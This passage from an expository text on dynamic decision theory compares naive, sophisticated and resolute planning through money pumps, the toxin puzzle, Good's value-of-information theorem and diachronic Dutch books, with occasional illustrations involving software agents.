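The naive agent expects to finish tomorrow, pays the 100, finishes late, and has paid 101.9 in total. The sophisticated agent knows that it would finish late, and this small lapse is enough to make paying nothing now feel better. It therefore pays nothing now and 201.8 in total. Kleinberg and colleagues show that as x, the amount due today, grows, the ratio of the sophisticated agent's cost to the naive agent's gets arbitrarily close to b.

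When the plan involves rewards instead of costs, the comparison reverses, and the naive agent can do better than the sophisticated one. Suppose a prize starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.9 a day for ten days, and the agent can take it once. The agent counts rewards today double. Nine days after the start, it would take 323, which it values at 645, rather than wait a day for 613. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so it would take the prize on day eight. By the same reasoning it would take the prize on day seven, and so on back to the start, where it takes 1. The naive agent expects to wait for 613 until day nine, when it takes 323. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, where b is the extra weight on immediate rewards (2 in this example), while a sophisticated agent's share can shrink exponentially as the task gets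 longer.

The sophisticated agent takes 1 at the start because it can't rely on itself to wait on the ninth day. Yet at the start, waiting for 613 feels far better to it than taking 1, and at every later stage it would still rather be on its way to the 613 than have taken 1. Lotito reports that Paul Grout and Valentino Dardanoni also found cases where naive choice leaves the agent better off than sophisticated choice. Grout's cases involve agents whose tastes change, and Dardanoni's involve agents whose tastes are stable but who violate expected utility.

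The agent can avoid this loss if it can cancel, in advance, the option of taking the prize on the ninth day. It will then wait on the eighth day and on every day before that, and get the full 613. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in any reward-collecting task, removing a small, well-chosen share of the options is enough to avoid exponential losses. However, the agent needs the power to remove those options, and someone has to know which ones to remove.

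Raising the reward for finishing a job can make an agent less likely to finish it. Suppose the first stage costs 3, and the agent can then finish at once for 3 or later for 5. The agent counts present costs double and gives up whenever the remaining cost, counted this way, exceeds the reward.

- With a reward of 9, the agent knows it would never finish late, because the 5 would feel like 10 when it fell due. It would therefore finish at once. The whole job feels like 6 + 3 = 9 at the start, so it takes the job.
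- With a reward of 10, it would be willing to finish late, and so it would put off the last step. The job now feels like 6 + 5 = 11, and it refuses.
- With a reward of 11, it takes the job and finishes late.

A sophisticated agent never starts a plan it will abandon, but a designer cannot assume that a bigger incentive will make the agent more willing to start.

#### Errors in self-prediction

These results all assume that the agent knows its bias exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues also study agents that multiply present costs by b but believe they use a different number. If an agent overestimates its bias, its total cost is at most the minimum cost multiplied by the number it believes. If it underestimates its bias, even slightly, it can do as badly as a naive agent. Suppose the true number is 2, the agent believes it is 1.9, and the cost of a job grows by a factor of 1.95 a day. Each day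 the agent prefers to wait, and wrongly predicts that it will do the job tomorrow. After ten days, the job costs it 795 instead of 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence from Stefano DellaVigna that most people seem to err in this dangerous direction. In terms of costs, an agent unsure of its later behaviour is safer expecting too little of itself than too much. But the theorems concern worst cases and don't show how these agents do on typical tasks.

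### Ties between later options

Backward induction needs a definite prediction at each choice point, and a tie doesn't provide one. Suppose the sure prize at Rhoda's choice point rises until it is exactly as good to her as the gamble, with a utility of 1.653. She will be indifferent when she gets there, but in advance she prefers the plan of taking the sure prize, which is worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.653 = 1.0079, to the plan of gambling, which is still worth 0.9901. Offered a certain million instead of entering the tree, she would turn it down if she expected to take the sure prize and accept it if she expected to gamble. An agent that maximizes expected utility doesn't have this problem, because a tie at the choice point means the plans are also tied in advance.

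The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used ties like these to compare theories that depart from expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories that violate only independence fail Seidenfeld's test, and theories that give up a complete and transitive ranking pass it. Hammond, McClennen and Wlodek Rabinowicz wrote replies. Rhoda could adopt a rule of breaking ties in favour of her earlier plan, and she would lose nothing by her later judgement. But her later choice would then depend on what she had planned, and sophisticated choice was supposed to avoid this kind of dependence on the past.

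### Briggs and Buchak on the refused bonus

Buchak has argued that Rhoda's preferences are rational, and that either sophistication or resoluteness can keep her out of trouble. Briggs replied that sophistication cannot. In Briggs's problem, someone offers Rhoda a bonus if she agrees to learn, before she chooses, whether the 0.11 event has happened. The bonus adds 0.005 to the utility of every outcome. If she accepts and the event has happened, she will gamble, so accepting is worth 0.9901 + 0.005 = 0.9951. If she refuses, she can choose the sure million in advance, which is worth 1. She therefore refuses, although accepting the bonus and then taking the million would have given her 1.005 whatever happened.

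Buchak agrees with Briggs that it is irrational to choose a strategy when a strictly better one is available, but they disagree about what "available" means. For Briggs, the better strategy is available because Rhoda can take each of its steps when the time comes. Buchak answers that Rhoda can never choose the whole strategy at a single time. If one's later choices are not up to one's present self, which is the usual reason for being sophisticated, then the better strategy was never an option for anyone.

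Buchak compares the case to a game between two people, one who decides whether to accept the bonus and one who later decides whether to gamble. Both would prefer the result in which the first accepts and the second takes the million. On the standard view in game theory, they are unlucky to miss this result but not irrational, because each does the best they can given what the other will do. Other theorists think the two players should agree on a joint plan and keep to it, which is resolute choice when applied to one person over time. Buchak leaves both positions open, but suggests that resolute choice may be better if the stages of a single life are unified in a way that separate people are not.

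Buchak's reply defends each stage of Rhoda against the charge of irrationality, but Rhoda still does not get the bonus. The reply is also weaker for an artificial agent whose designer writes the whole policy in advance, because the designer can choose the better strategy then, provided that the agent will carry it out. Sophistication can also lead an agent to refuse free information, a related drawback that does not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

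### Money pumps against agents with foresight

A sophisticated agent can sometimes avoid a money pump by foreseeing it. Suppose the trader offers to sell Alex B, then A, then C again, but leaves as soon as Alex refuses an offer. A sophisticated Alex buys B for a dollar and then stops, because he sees that buying A would lead him back to C. He ends up with B and $99, which he prefers to his original C and $100.

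Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that a more persistent trader can still exploit Alex. This trader comes three times, whatever Alex did before, and each time offers him the computer he prefers to the one he has.

- In the last round, Alex will accept whatever he is offered.
- In the second round, if he has B, accepting will leave him with C in the end and refusing will leave him with A. He prefers C, so he will accept. If he still has C, accepting leads to A and refusing to B, so he will accept then too.
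- In the first round, accepting therefore leads to C and refusing leads to A. He prefers C, so he accepts.

Alex ends up with C and $97, exactly like a naive agent, although he predicted every step correctly.

One objection is that this reasoning works only if Alex trusts his own later rationality even at points he could reach only by choosing irrationally, such as the second round after refusing in the first. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answered it in 2020 with a shorter money pump. Suppose Alex already has A. He can pay a dollar to end all dealings. If he doesn't pay, the trader will offer to swap A for B at no charge and, if he refuses, to swap A for C. He prefers C to A, so he would accept the last offer. He prefers B to C, so he would accept B when offered it. He prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so he pays at the start. Every move that backward induction recommends here ends the dealings,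 so Alex never has to predict what he would do after a mistake. If he had refused all three offers, he would have kept A for free.

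## Resolute choice: carrying out the plan already chosen

A resolute Alex would not pay the trader. His preferences are still circular, so he has no single best plan, but he can decide at the start to refuse every offer, which is better than paying, and carry out that plan. To do so, he has to turn down C at the last offer, even though he prefers it to A, which he already has.

Edward McClennen worked out the theory behind this behaviour in a 1990 book, *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In *Connections*, one of the later chapters, McClennen presents resolute choice as the solution to "a very specific problem", the dynamic inconsistency of agents who value gambles in ways that do not fit expected utility.

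### What a resolute agent gives up

An agent partway through a decision tree can ask three questions about the steps that remain, as Lotito explains in setting out McClennen's theory.

- Which continuations are acceptable from here?
- Which continuations belong to a plan that was acceptable at the start?
- Which continuations would be acceptable if the rest of the tree were a new problem with no past?

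Dynamic consistency requires an agent partway through a plan to choose the act it planned. Separability requires it to choose the act it would choose if the rest of the decision were a fresh problem. If the agent's preferences violate independence, these acts can differ, and then it cannot satisfy both conditions.

McClennen adds two conditions on whole plans. Simple reduction requires an agent that chooses only once, at the start, to rank plans solely by their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes. Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence requires the agent to choose the same plan whether it must take each step itself or can hand the plan to a machine.

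McClennen tests the three approaches on a tree built from gambles that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised. The agent prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. It also prefers a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, even with a dollar added to every outcome of the second gamble. At the first choice point, the agent can take that second gamble with the extra dollar or go on. If it goes on, it has a 34 per cent chance of reaching a second choice point, where it chooses between the sure $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500. Otherwise it gets nothing.

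| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Prospect it ends up with | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Go on | Sure $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400 | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Sweetened gamble | None | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 | Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence |
| Resolute | Go on | Chance of $2,500 | 33% chance of $2,500 | Separability |

The sweetened gamble would have left the naive agent a dollar better off whatever happened. The sophisticated agent avoids that loss but gets a prospect it likes less than the resolute agent's. The resolute agent gets the prospect it liked best at the outset, but it has to turn down $2,400 that it would have taken if that choice had been the whole problem.

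### An arrangement between earlier and later selves

An agent may turn the money down because its earlier and later selves can both gain by coordinating. McClennen's *Rethinking rational cooperation* describes his 1990 book as a case for letting rational agents coordinate with their own future selves. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* has an example that shows what each self might gain. Irene wants to diet but expects to give up, so she considers having her dentist wire her jaw shut. Sticking to the diet unaided is worth 5 to the earlier Irene and 3 to the later one. A wired jaw is worth 4 and 1 to them, and an abandoned diet 1 and 5. If the earlier Irene expects the later one to give up, she has her jaw wired and they get 4 and 1, although both would prefer the 5 and 3 from sticking to the diet unaided.

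The weak point comes after the time for the dentist has passed, when the later Irene's jaw is free and giving up is worth 5 to her, compared with 3 for carrying on. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief may keep her to the diet. If she expects to diet again, she has a stronger motive, because a lapse now makes the dentist more likely next time. But if she diets only once, she can benefit from having been trusted and still eat.

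According to Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen asks the later self to carry out an earlier plan only if the agent can defend it both when making it and when acting on it. This restriction matters for Rhoda and her $1 million tree. If nobody sells a way to bind her, the later Rhoda can have the gamble she wants, and she loses 0.653 by keeping to the plan. If the earlier Rhoda could and would buy a binding, the later Rhoda would end up with the million minus the fee. It is only in this second case that both Rhodas gain from her taking the million unbound.

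### A power, a kind of preference, or a rule

Writers use "resolute" in different senses that lead to the same choice in Rhoda's tree. In one sense, a resolute agent has an internal power to commit. Rhoda reaches the choice point, ranks the gamble higher, and takes the million anyway because she resolved to.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, instead locates the change in her preferences. A risk that she has already run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it is still relevant, so she keeps the closed branch in her formula at the choice point. The sure million is still worth 1 and the gamble is still worth 0.9901, so she now prefers the million and needs no willpower to take it. She does need to remember the earlier risk accurately, because the same formula would favor the gamble if the closed branch had held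 nothing instead of $1 million, or if her chance of reaching this point had been 0.3 instead of 0.11.

Resoluteness can also be a rule for executing plans. The agent compares plans once, stores the one it ranks highest and carries out its steps, without ranking options again at later choice points. This version is the easiest to build into software, which only has to store the plan and keep following it.

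Lotito calls Machina's theory substantially equivalent to McClennen's. This is true for an agent that planned ahead and then met only chance events, but the theories can differ if Rhoda reaches the choice point knowing what risks she has run without having made a plan. On Machina's theory, she takes the million. If she relies instead on her power to commit, she has no resolution to keep, so she gambles. Similarly, a program that executes stored plans has no plan to execute. McClennen left open the possibility of asking what one would have resolved if one had considered the matter earlier, and Piper argues that McClennen's theory implies it. Asking this is close to updateless choice, which values plans from a standpoint the agent may never have occupied.

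### Finding a plan worth keeping

A resolute agent also has to find its plan, which is difficult because it can't rely on backward induction. Backward induction is a form of dynamic programming, which builds the best solution to a large problem from the best solutions to its parts. It relies on Bellman's principle, that the best plan for a whole decision tree is also best in each part of the tree taken alone. Jaffray points out that this principle depends on separability, which a resolute agent has given up.

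In Jaffray's urn, described earlier, only the number of red balls is known. A winning bet pays 100, and a bet on black or yellow also earns a bonus of 2, win or lose. The ambiguity-averse agent treats a bet on black alone, or yellow alone, as if its chance of winning were 0.2. When the coin is tossed before the bet, the best plan is to bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, which has the same known chance of winning as red and also earns the bonus. If only the tails branch changes, so that the agent can bet on black there but not on yellow, any plan that includes a bet on black has an unknown chance of winning. The bonus is too small to make up for that, so the best plan is to bet on red both times. The best bet after heads has changed because the options after tails changed, so a calculation confined to the heads branch could not have found it.

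A sophisticated agent can use backward induction here, but it may end up with less as a result. Suppose it can again bet on yellow after tails, and can also have someone else place the black-or-yellow bet before the toss, for a bonus of only 1. It foresees that it would switch to red whether the coin lands heads or tails, and that this is worth 33.3. So it delegates the black-or-yellow bet, which is worth 34.3, and ends up with 1 less, whatever happens, than if it had placed that bet itself.

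Even a modest tree has far too many plans to solve the problem by comparing them all directly, so Jaffray's procedure works from a shortlist of undominated plans. A plan is undominated if no other plan does at least as well in every event and better in at least one.

1. Give every event some positive probability, and use ordinary dynamic programming to find the plan with the highest expected gain. This plan is undominated, because any plan that dominated it would have a higher expected gain. Repeat with other probabilities to lengthen the list.
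2. Work back from the end of the smaller tree that these plans make up. At each choice point, compare only continuations that come whole from a listed plan, and keep the one that the agent's real preferences rank highest.
3. The plan left at the start is undominated, and the agent carries it out.

The probabilities in step 1 only generate candidates and need not be the agent's beliefs. The word "whole" in step 2 matters because moves from different undominated plans can combine into a dominated one. In a simpler example than Jaffray's, someone tosses a coin and then draws a card. The agent can bet on red before the toss to win 11, or bet on red or black after the toss to win 10. Betting on red after heads belongs to the undominated plan "red after heads, black after tails", and betting on red after tails belongs to the opposite plan, which is also undominated. But if the agent combines these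 two moves and bets on red whichever way the coin lands, it wins 10 when the card is red, while the early bet would have won 11. Jaffray shows that an agent is safe from money pumps if each of its moves belongs to some undominated plan, but that it can still combine such moves into a loss like this one.

Jaffray doubts that later selves would accept every sacrifice, so a second version of the procedure limits how much each self gives up. A self accepts a continuation only if it is worth at most a set amount less than the best one that self could enforce. With this limit, the procedure may fail to find any plan. If Rhoda's later self accepted a sacrifice of at most 0.5, she would not take the sure million, because it is worth 0.653 less to her than the gamble.

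### The toxin puzzle

Resolute choice faces its hardest cases when the agent gains from having the plan but gains nothing by carrying it out. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers a person $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the billionaire pays by ten the next morning, hours before the time for drinking, and the person is then free not to drink the toxin.

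The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hitman to enforce the drinking, promising someone else that you will drink, or having a hypnotist implant the intention. If the million is worth 1,000 and the illness −10, then intending to drink and drinking is worth 990, intending to drink but not drinking is worth 1,000, and not intending to drink is worth 0.

A sophisticated person predicts that they will not drink, since by the afternoon drinking brings only illness. They can't intend what they are sure they won't do, so they get 0. A resolute person forms the intention, is paid, drinks, and gets 990. It is less clear what a naive person gets. Nobody can adopt the plan "intend to drink, then don't", because someone who plans not to drink doesn't intend to drink. The naive person may therefore sincerely plan to drink and then reconsider in the afternoon, which would earn the full 1,000. Verbeek,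 in *Justifying Rational Choice*, replies that the billionaire would see such a plan as worthless. Kavka's account of intention supports Verbeek. If an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, the scanner should find no intention to drink in someone who is certain to reconsider.

Kavka thinks the puzzle arises because reasons for intending to do something can differ from reasons for doing it. The million-dollar prize gives the person a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and they can no more intend at will than believe at will.

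#### The case for drinking

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier hold that a rational person drinks the toxin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they argue that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns. In the toxin case, always choosing the best act available at the time earns 0, while being ready to keep plans that one did well to adopt earns 990. They conclude that someone who deliberates in the better way has to drink when the afternoon comes.

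A story from Derek Parfit casts doubt on the last step. A robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe swallows a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him, and the robber leaves. Taking the drug was sensible, but Moe's raving is not. Likewise, it may be useful to become disposed to drink the toxin but still a mistake to drink it. Gauthier and McClennen could answer that Moe has stopped deliberating, whereas their drinker can cite a policy that has just made them rich as a reason to drink. But by then the drinker keeps the money whether or not they drink, and many philosophers cannot accept the conclusion that drinking is rational.

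Verbeek raises a different problem for arguments from success, which is that sometimes no result counts as the best. For example, an agent that tries to minimize its greatest possible regret can either take B now or go on and choose between A and C.

| Option | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret among all three | Greatest regret between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
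| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

A naive agent goes on in order to get A and then takes C, which it had ranked last. A sophisticated agent takes B, and a resolute agent follows its plan and gets A. The resolute agent did not necessarily do best, however. In pairwise comparisons it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so a critic can point out that it gave up C, which it prefers to A.

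### Bratman on regret and Holton on resolutions

Michael Bratman, whose account of plans later influenced the design of software agents, defends a narrower kind of resoluteness. In the encyclopedia's summary, he argues that because people organize their reasoning around plans and could not pursue complex goals without them, there is a general rational pressure to keep a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. This pressure is enough to resolve Abraham's case, because if he can't rank sacrificing Isaac against turning back, he has no reason to drop his original plan and so should not drift into the one outcome he had ruled out.

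Temptation cases need a further condition, because the tempted agent does prefer to deviate. Bratman advises against changing a plan if the agent will regret the change when the plan ends, or at suitable stages along the way. Quinn's man with the electric device will regret it if he keeps moving up one setting, so he should stop where he planned. The same condition gives no reason to drink the toxin, since someone who leaves the vial alone wakes up healthy and rich with nothing to regret. Bratman allows that regret is sometimes misguided, so the condition has exceptions. In later work he moves away from the idea that a resolute person acts against their present preferences, and suggests that they may be under rational pressure to change those preferences.

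Some critics think people don't need plans to deal with temptation. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman describe someone who surfs the web when they should be writing a memo. One more second of surfing never matters, but enough seconds will keep the memo from getting written. The person has to stop early enough to write it, and on this view it doesn't matter whether they stop at a moment they had planned.

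*Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) sets out Richard Holton's view that people resist temptation by not reconsidering what they have resolved to do. Holton thinks that temptation usually corrupts a person's judgement before it changes their behaviour. A smoker who lights up has generally come to think that one cigarette would be fine. A resolution guards against this by pairing an intention not to smoke with an intention not to reconsider. If the smoker never reopens the question, their judgement has no chance to shift. This differs from McClennen's account, in which the agent makes a choice it disprefers, because Holton's agent avoids finding out what it would now prefer.

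The added intention might not help, because it could give way to the same temptation. Liberman argues that a rational person who sees a reason for some end will see an equally strong reason for the only sensible means to it. If an open packet seems to give the smoker a reason to smoke, and they can't sensibly smoke without first revising their resolution, they will seem to have just as strong a reason to revise it. Liberman proposes pairing the first intention with a desire not to reconsider, because a desire might block a temptation that an intention can't. The problem is smaller in a program, where a designer can make the step that reopens deliberation unreachable, but an agent that can't reconsider also can't notice good reasons to do so.

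### Why should the later self comply?

The most general challenge to resolute choice is that rationality imposes no requirements across time. *Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls a requirement synchronic if it concerns how things ought to be at a time, and diachronic if it concerns how they ought to be across time. Time-slice rationality is the view that no fundamental requirement is diachronic. On this view, whether an agent is rational at a given moment depends only on what it believes, wants and decides at that moment.

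Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, reaches this view by asking what an agent's options are. If "ought" is to guide action, an option must be something the agent can do and believes it can do, and its options must depend only on its beliefs and desires. Hedden argues that only the decisions the agent can make now meet these conditions. A sequence of acts that extends into next year is not an option, so nobody chooses a losing sequence, and the loss does not prove anyone irrational.

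One of Hedden's examples, borrowed from Parfit, is a 20-year-old Russian nobleman who supports the left and knows that he will support the right by middle age. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of his inheritance to the left when he is 60. At 60 he will be free to give another $50,000 to the right. At both ages he would rather give nothing than make two donations that cancel out. Yet at 20 he prefers to sign no matter what he will do at 60, and at 60 he prefers to give no matter what he did at 20, so the $100,000 is wasted. Hedden compares the two selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, each of whom does better by defecting whatever the other does. McClennen would have the two selves cooperate and keep the money. Hedden thinks neither self is irrational for failing to cooperate, unless one of them was able to bind the other and knew it.

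DiGiovanni uses the same view to argue that merely intending a later act does not bind the later self to do it, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges others to follow it. The later self also knows more. A policy may maximize expected money for an agent that is still uncertain, but the later self can already see the result. People carry out most intentions because nothing relevant changes between the decision and the act, or because the later self has its own motives, such as guilt about breaking a promise. Neither reason applies to the toxin drinker. In practice, DiGiovanni worries about fake commitments, in which people overrate the power of their intentions and make sacrifices for benefits that only a real commitment could have brought.

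One reply starts from the fact that people would pay to be bound to their plans. Joe Carlsmith considers a traveller whom a driver will rescue from the desert only if the driver expects payment afterwards. The traveller would gladly rig up a bomb set to go off if they didn't pay, so Carlsmith asks why they shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni answers with a case in which the traveller is already safe in the city and a harmless driver demands that the traveller's mother burn $5. She values her child's survival as much as the traveller does, but burning the money would do nothing for it.

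A resolute agent can also look superstitious. The encyclopedia suggests that people might manage to intend to drink the toxin because they half believe they would be jinxed if they took the money and didn't drink. A resolute agent seems to drink without believing in the jinx. But defenders of resolute choice have a test that a superstitious person lacks. Gauthier and McClennen ask for loyalty only to plans that the agent did well to adopt, and McClennen also wants the later self to be able to defend the plan. When all of an act's benefits are in the past, however, as with drinking the toxin, it is hard to see how the later self could defend carrying out the plan.

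This challenge is most damaging to resoluteness as a power to commit, because that version needs a later self who sees the better option and declines it. Machina's agent can largely accept the challenge, because its memory of past risks is part of its present state of mind and its present preferences favour the planned act, though it still violates separability. A program that executes a stored plan makes no new decision that could be irrational, and DiGiovanni agrees that an agent able to bind its later self to avoid a loss ought to do so. Much therefore depends on how an artificial agent is built. It is bound to its plan if the surrounding software makes it carry the plan out, but it has only an intention if it rereads the plan at every step and then decides what to do.

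### What the guarantee covers

Resoluteness protects an agent from sure loss in a finite tree that the agent has foreseen completely. The agent has finitely many plans, and dominance has no cycles, so at least one plan is undominated. Suppose the agent never chooses a plan when another would do better whatever happens. Rhoda's formula and the rule that lets Alex reject paying a dollar for the computer he already has both meet this condition. If the agent then carries out every step, it gets the outcomes of an undominated plan. An exploiter whose offers are all in the tree therefore cannot make the agent certain to end up worse off than it would have under some other plan.

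The argument works only if the tree is finite. Hedden retells a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius and colleagues in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to someone one at a time. The eater goes to hell if they eat infinitely many slices and to heaven otherwise. They care first about heaven and then about eating as much apple as possible. A resolute eater can plan to stop after a million slices and avoid hell. But stopping after a million and one would certainly have been better, and the same is true of every finite number, so they have no undominated plan to choose.

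Even in a finite tree, resolute choice protects only against losses that are certain. A resolute database agent that overrates its backup test will faithfully carry out a poor plan. The protection also assumes that the agent's values stay the same throughout. If the nobleman's 20-year-old self sets the plan, the money goes to the left and the 60-year-old gives nothing. This avoids waste but leaves the older man with the result he likes least.

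The tree must also include everything that will happen. Verbeek notes that dynamic consistency is a plausible requirement only if the agent receives no unforeseen information between making the plan and acting on it. Alex could refuse the trader's three offers because he knew about all of them in advance. Suppose instead that three strangers, each unexpected, make him the offers from the original money pump one after another. Each time, the only plans in his tree are to accept or refuse, and he accepts. He resolutely carries out the best plan in each of three small trees, but ends up with his original computer and three dollars less.

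## Evidence the plan foresaw and evidence it did not

Alex lost three dollars to the strangers because his decision tree didn't include their offers. An agent that learns something new therefore has to check whether its plan already allowed for that information.

The database agent planned to migrate if the test passed and to stop if it failed. If the test fails, the agent becomes much less confident in the backup and stops, as planned. Suppose instead that midway through the job it reads some of the records and finds that the data belong to another customer, and the test then passes. Under the plan as worded, the agent should still migrate, but it valued that step at 8.86 on the assumption that a sound backup would hold the right data. Migrating now would put one company's records into another company's database.

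### Why free information does not hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, an agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free information before it chooses. The database example shows how the proof works. Each entry in the table is the probability of a test result multiplied by the expected utility of an act after that result.

| | Test passes | Test fails | Total |
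|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate | 7.75 | −2.75 | 5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better act in each column | 7.75 | 0 | 7.75 |

An agent that chooses without the test has to pick a whole row, so it can get at most 5. An agent that tests first can pick the better entry in each column, and gets 7.75. No row can have a higher total than this, because no entry in a row is larger than the highest entry in its column. The same reasoning works for any number of acts and results. If f(a, k) is the entry for act a and result k, then

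Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k).

The two sides are equal when the same act is best after every result. If the agent had started 99 per cent sure of the backup, it would still be 86 per cent sure after a failed test. That is above the break-even point of 80 per cent, so the agent would migrate either way and the test would be worth nothing. In the original example the test is worth 2.75, so the agent should run it if it costs less than that.

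Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a gambler should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one based on less is just as correct given the evidence it uses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of Good's argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good also applied the theorem to evidence an agent already has. Consulting a record is an observation, so an agent should read its notes before acting if reading them takes almost no time or effort.

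The proof needs more than an agent that likes to be well informed.

- Looking costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities.
- Looking changes neither the facts on which success depends nor the value of the outcomes.
- The agent will conditionalize on what it learns and maximize expected utility with the same goals, and it knows this in advance.
- The possible findings exclude one another and cover every case, and the agent can tell which one it has received.

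Looking at evidence can change the value of an outcome. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by Schwarz, describes someone who would rather read a crime novel than a biography. They should not look up the villain's name before choosing, because that would spoil the novel. In another of the paper's cases, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes a person would take if they had no evidence, and has put a dollar in that box. If the person trusts the prediction completely, they expect to win the dollar by choosing without evidence. If they first read a note that is 90 per cent reliable about which box holds the dollar, they will follow the note, and their expected winnings fall to 90 cents.

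Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue against the assumption that an agent can tell what it has learned. Their example is a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A glance shows where the hand is to within one position either way. A person can bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins, so neither is worth buying before looking. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 possible. Two of these are even, so the person buys the bet on even and loses 60 cents. At every position, the glance favors the losing bet, so anyone who looks is certain to lose.

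The person could avoid the loss if they knew exactly which three positions their glance had left open, because the hand must be at the middle one. Ahmed and Salow think a glance cannot give them that knowledge. One objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that a supposed platitude should not depend on a disputed theory of perception. Another objection is that a glance would leave the person much more confident in the middle position than in its neighbours. If they gave the middle position, 53, a probability of 0.8, they would buy the winning bet. The problem does not arise for an agent that reads a plain "pass" or "fail", but a blurred signal can make free information harmful even to an agent that updates and chooses correctly.

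### Agents that refuse free information

Rhoda does not maximize expected utility, so Good's theorem does not apply to her. In Briggs's problem, she gave up a bonus to avoid learning, before she chose, whether the event with probability 0.11 had happened, because she foresaw that the news could lead her to gamble.

In *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, Wakker (1988) proved that any agent that violates independence will refuse free information in some situation. Suppose an agent prefers lottery B to lottery A, but prefers a mixture of A with some fixed lottery to the same mixture of B. A chance event decides whether the agent gets the fixed lottery or its choice of A or B. If the agent learns the outcome before choosing, it will take B whenever it has a choice, so accepting the information amounts to choosing the mixture with B. If it chooses without the information, it can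 have the mixture with A, which it prefers, so it refuses the information.

Wakker sets aside ordinary reasons for not wanting information, such as fear of bad news or responsibility, and thinks a model should include them among the outcomes. He also acknowledges that a critic might call the argument circular, since a defender of independence can always say that information someone refuses was not really free.

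The argument applies only to a sophisticated agent, which foresees its later choice but cannot settle it in advance. Naive Rhoda is happy to listen because she expects to take the million whatever she hears, but she then gambles. Resolute Rhoda can listen and still take the million. More generally, free information cannot make a resolute agent's best plan worse, provided the agent values plans only by the prospects they give, because it can ignore the news and carry out any plan it could have carried out in ignorance. It can therefore violate independence without ever having to pay to avoid information.

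### Betting against a faulty updating rule

Good's theorem relies on conditionalization, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people count this in favour of the rule. A more famous argument for conditionalization uses bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee it a loss. In a diachronic Dutch book, the agent makes some of the bets before it learns something and others afterwards. David Lewis devised one against agents that plan to update by any other rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

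Suppose the database agent values every dollar equally and uses the faulty rule mentioned earlier, so a failed test lowers its confidence in the backup to 0.85 instead of 0.36. A trader who knows this can proceed as follows.

1. Before the test, the trader pays the agent $288 for a ticket that will pay $800 if the backup is sound. They cancel the sale if the test passes. The agent considers this fair, because it now gives the backup a 0.36 chance of being sound if the test fails.
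2. They also make a side bet, in which the agent pays $49 if the test passes and receives $343 if it fails. This is fair too, since the agent gives failure a probability of 0.125.
3. If the test fails, the trader offers the ticket back for $680. With its confidence now at 0.85, the agent considers this fair and buys it.

If the test passes, the agent loses the side bet and is down $49. If it fails, the agent has sold a ticket for $288 and bought it back for $680, which costs it $392. The side bet returns $343, so the agent is again down $49.

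Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that an agent would foresee this and refuse the early bets. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, thinks Skyrms has a compelling reply, which is that the trader can do what the persistent trader did to Alex and return after a failed test even if the agent has refused everything so far. The agent knows that it would then pay $680 for a ticket worth $288 by its present beliefs. With a 0.125 chance of failure, its expected loss is already $49, and the early bets only make this loss certain. If the trader adds a dollar to them, a sophisticated agent will accept and lose $48 for certain, though it could have kept its money by refusing every trade. A resolute agent can plan to refuse every trade, including the last, and keep to this plan after the test fails.

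The trader needs to know the agent's rule in advance, because the rule determines the size of the side bet. For this reason, Skyrms (1993), in *Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, tests a whole strategy for forming beliefs, which consists of today's prices for bets and a rule that assigns new prices to each possible observation. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, an agent without such a rule can adopt any new probabilities after the evidence arrives without becoming vulnerable to this kind of Dutch book. The argument therefore does not constrain how an agent should respond to evidence for which it had no rule.

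### Later beliefs that deserve no trust

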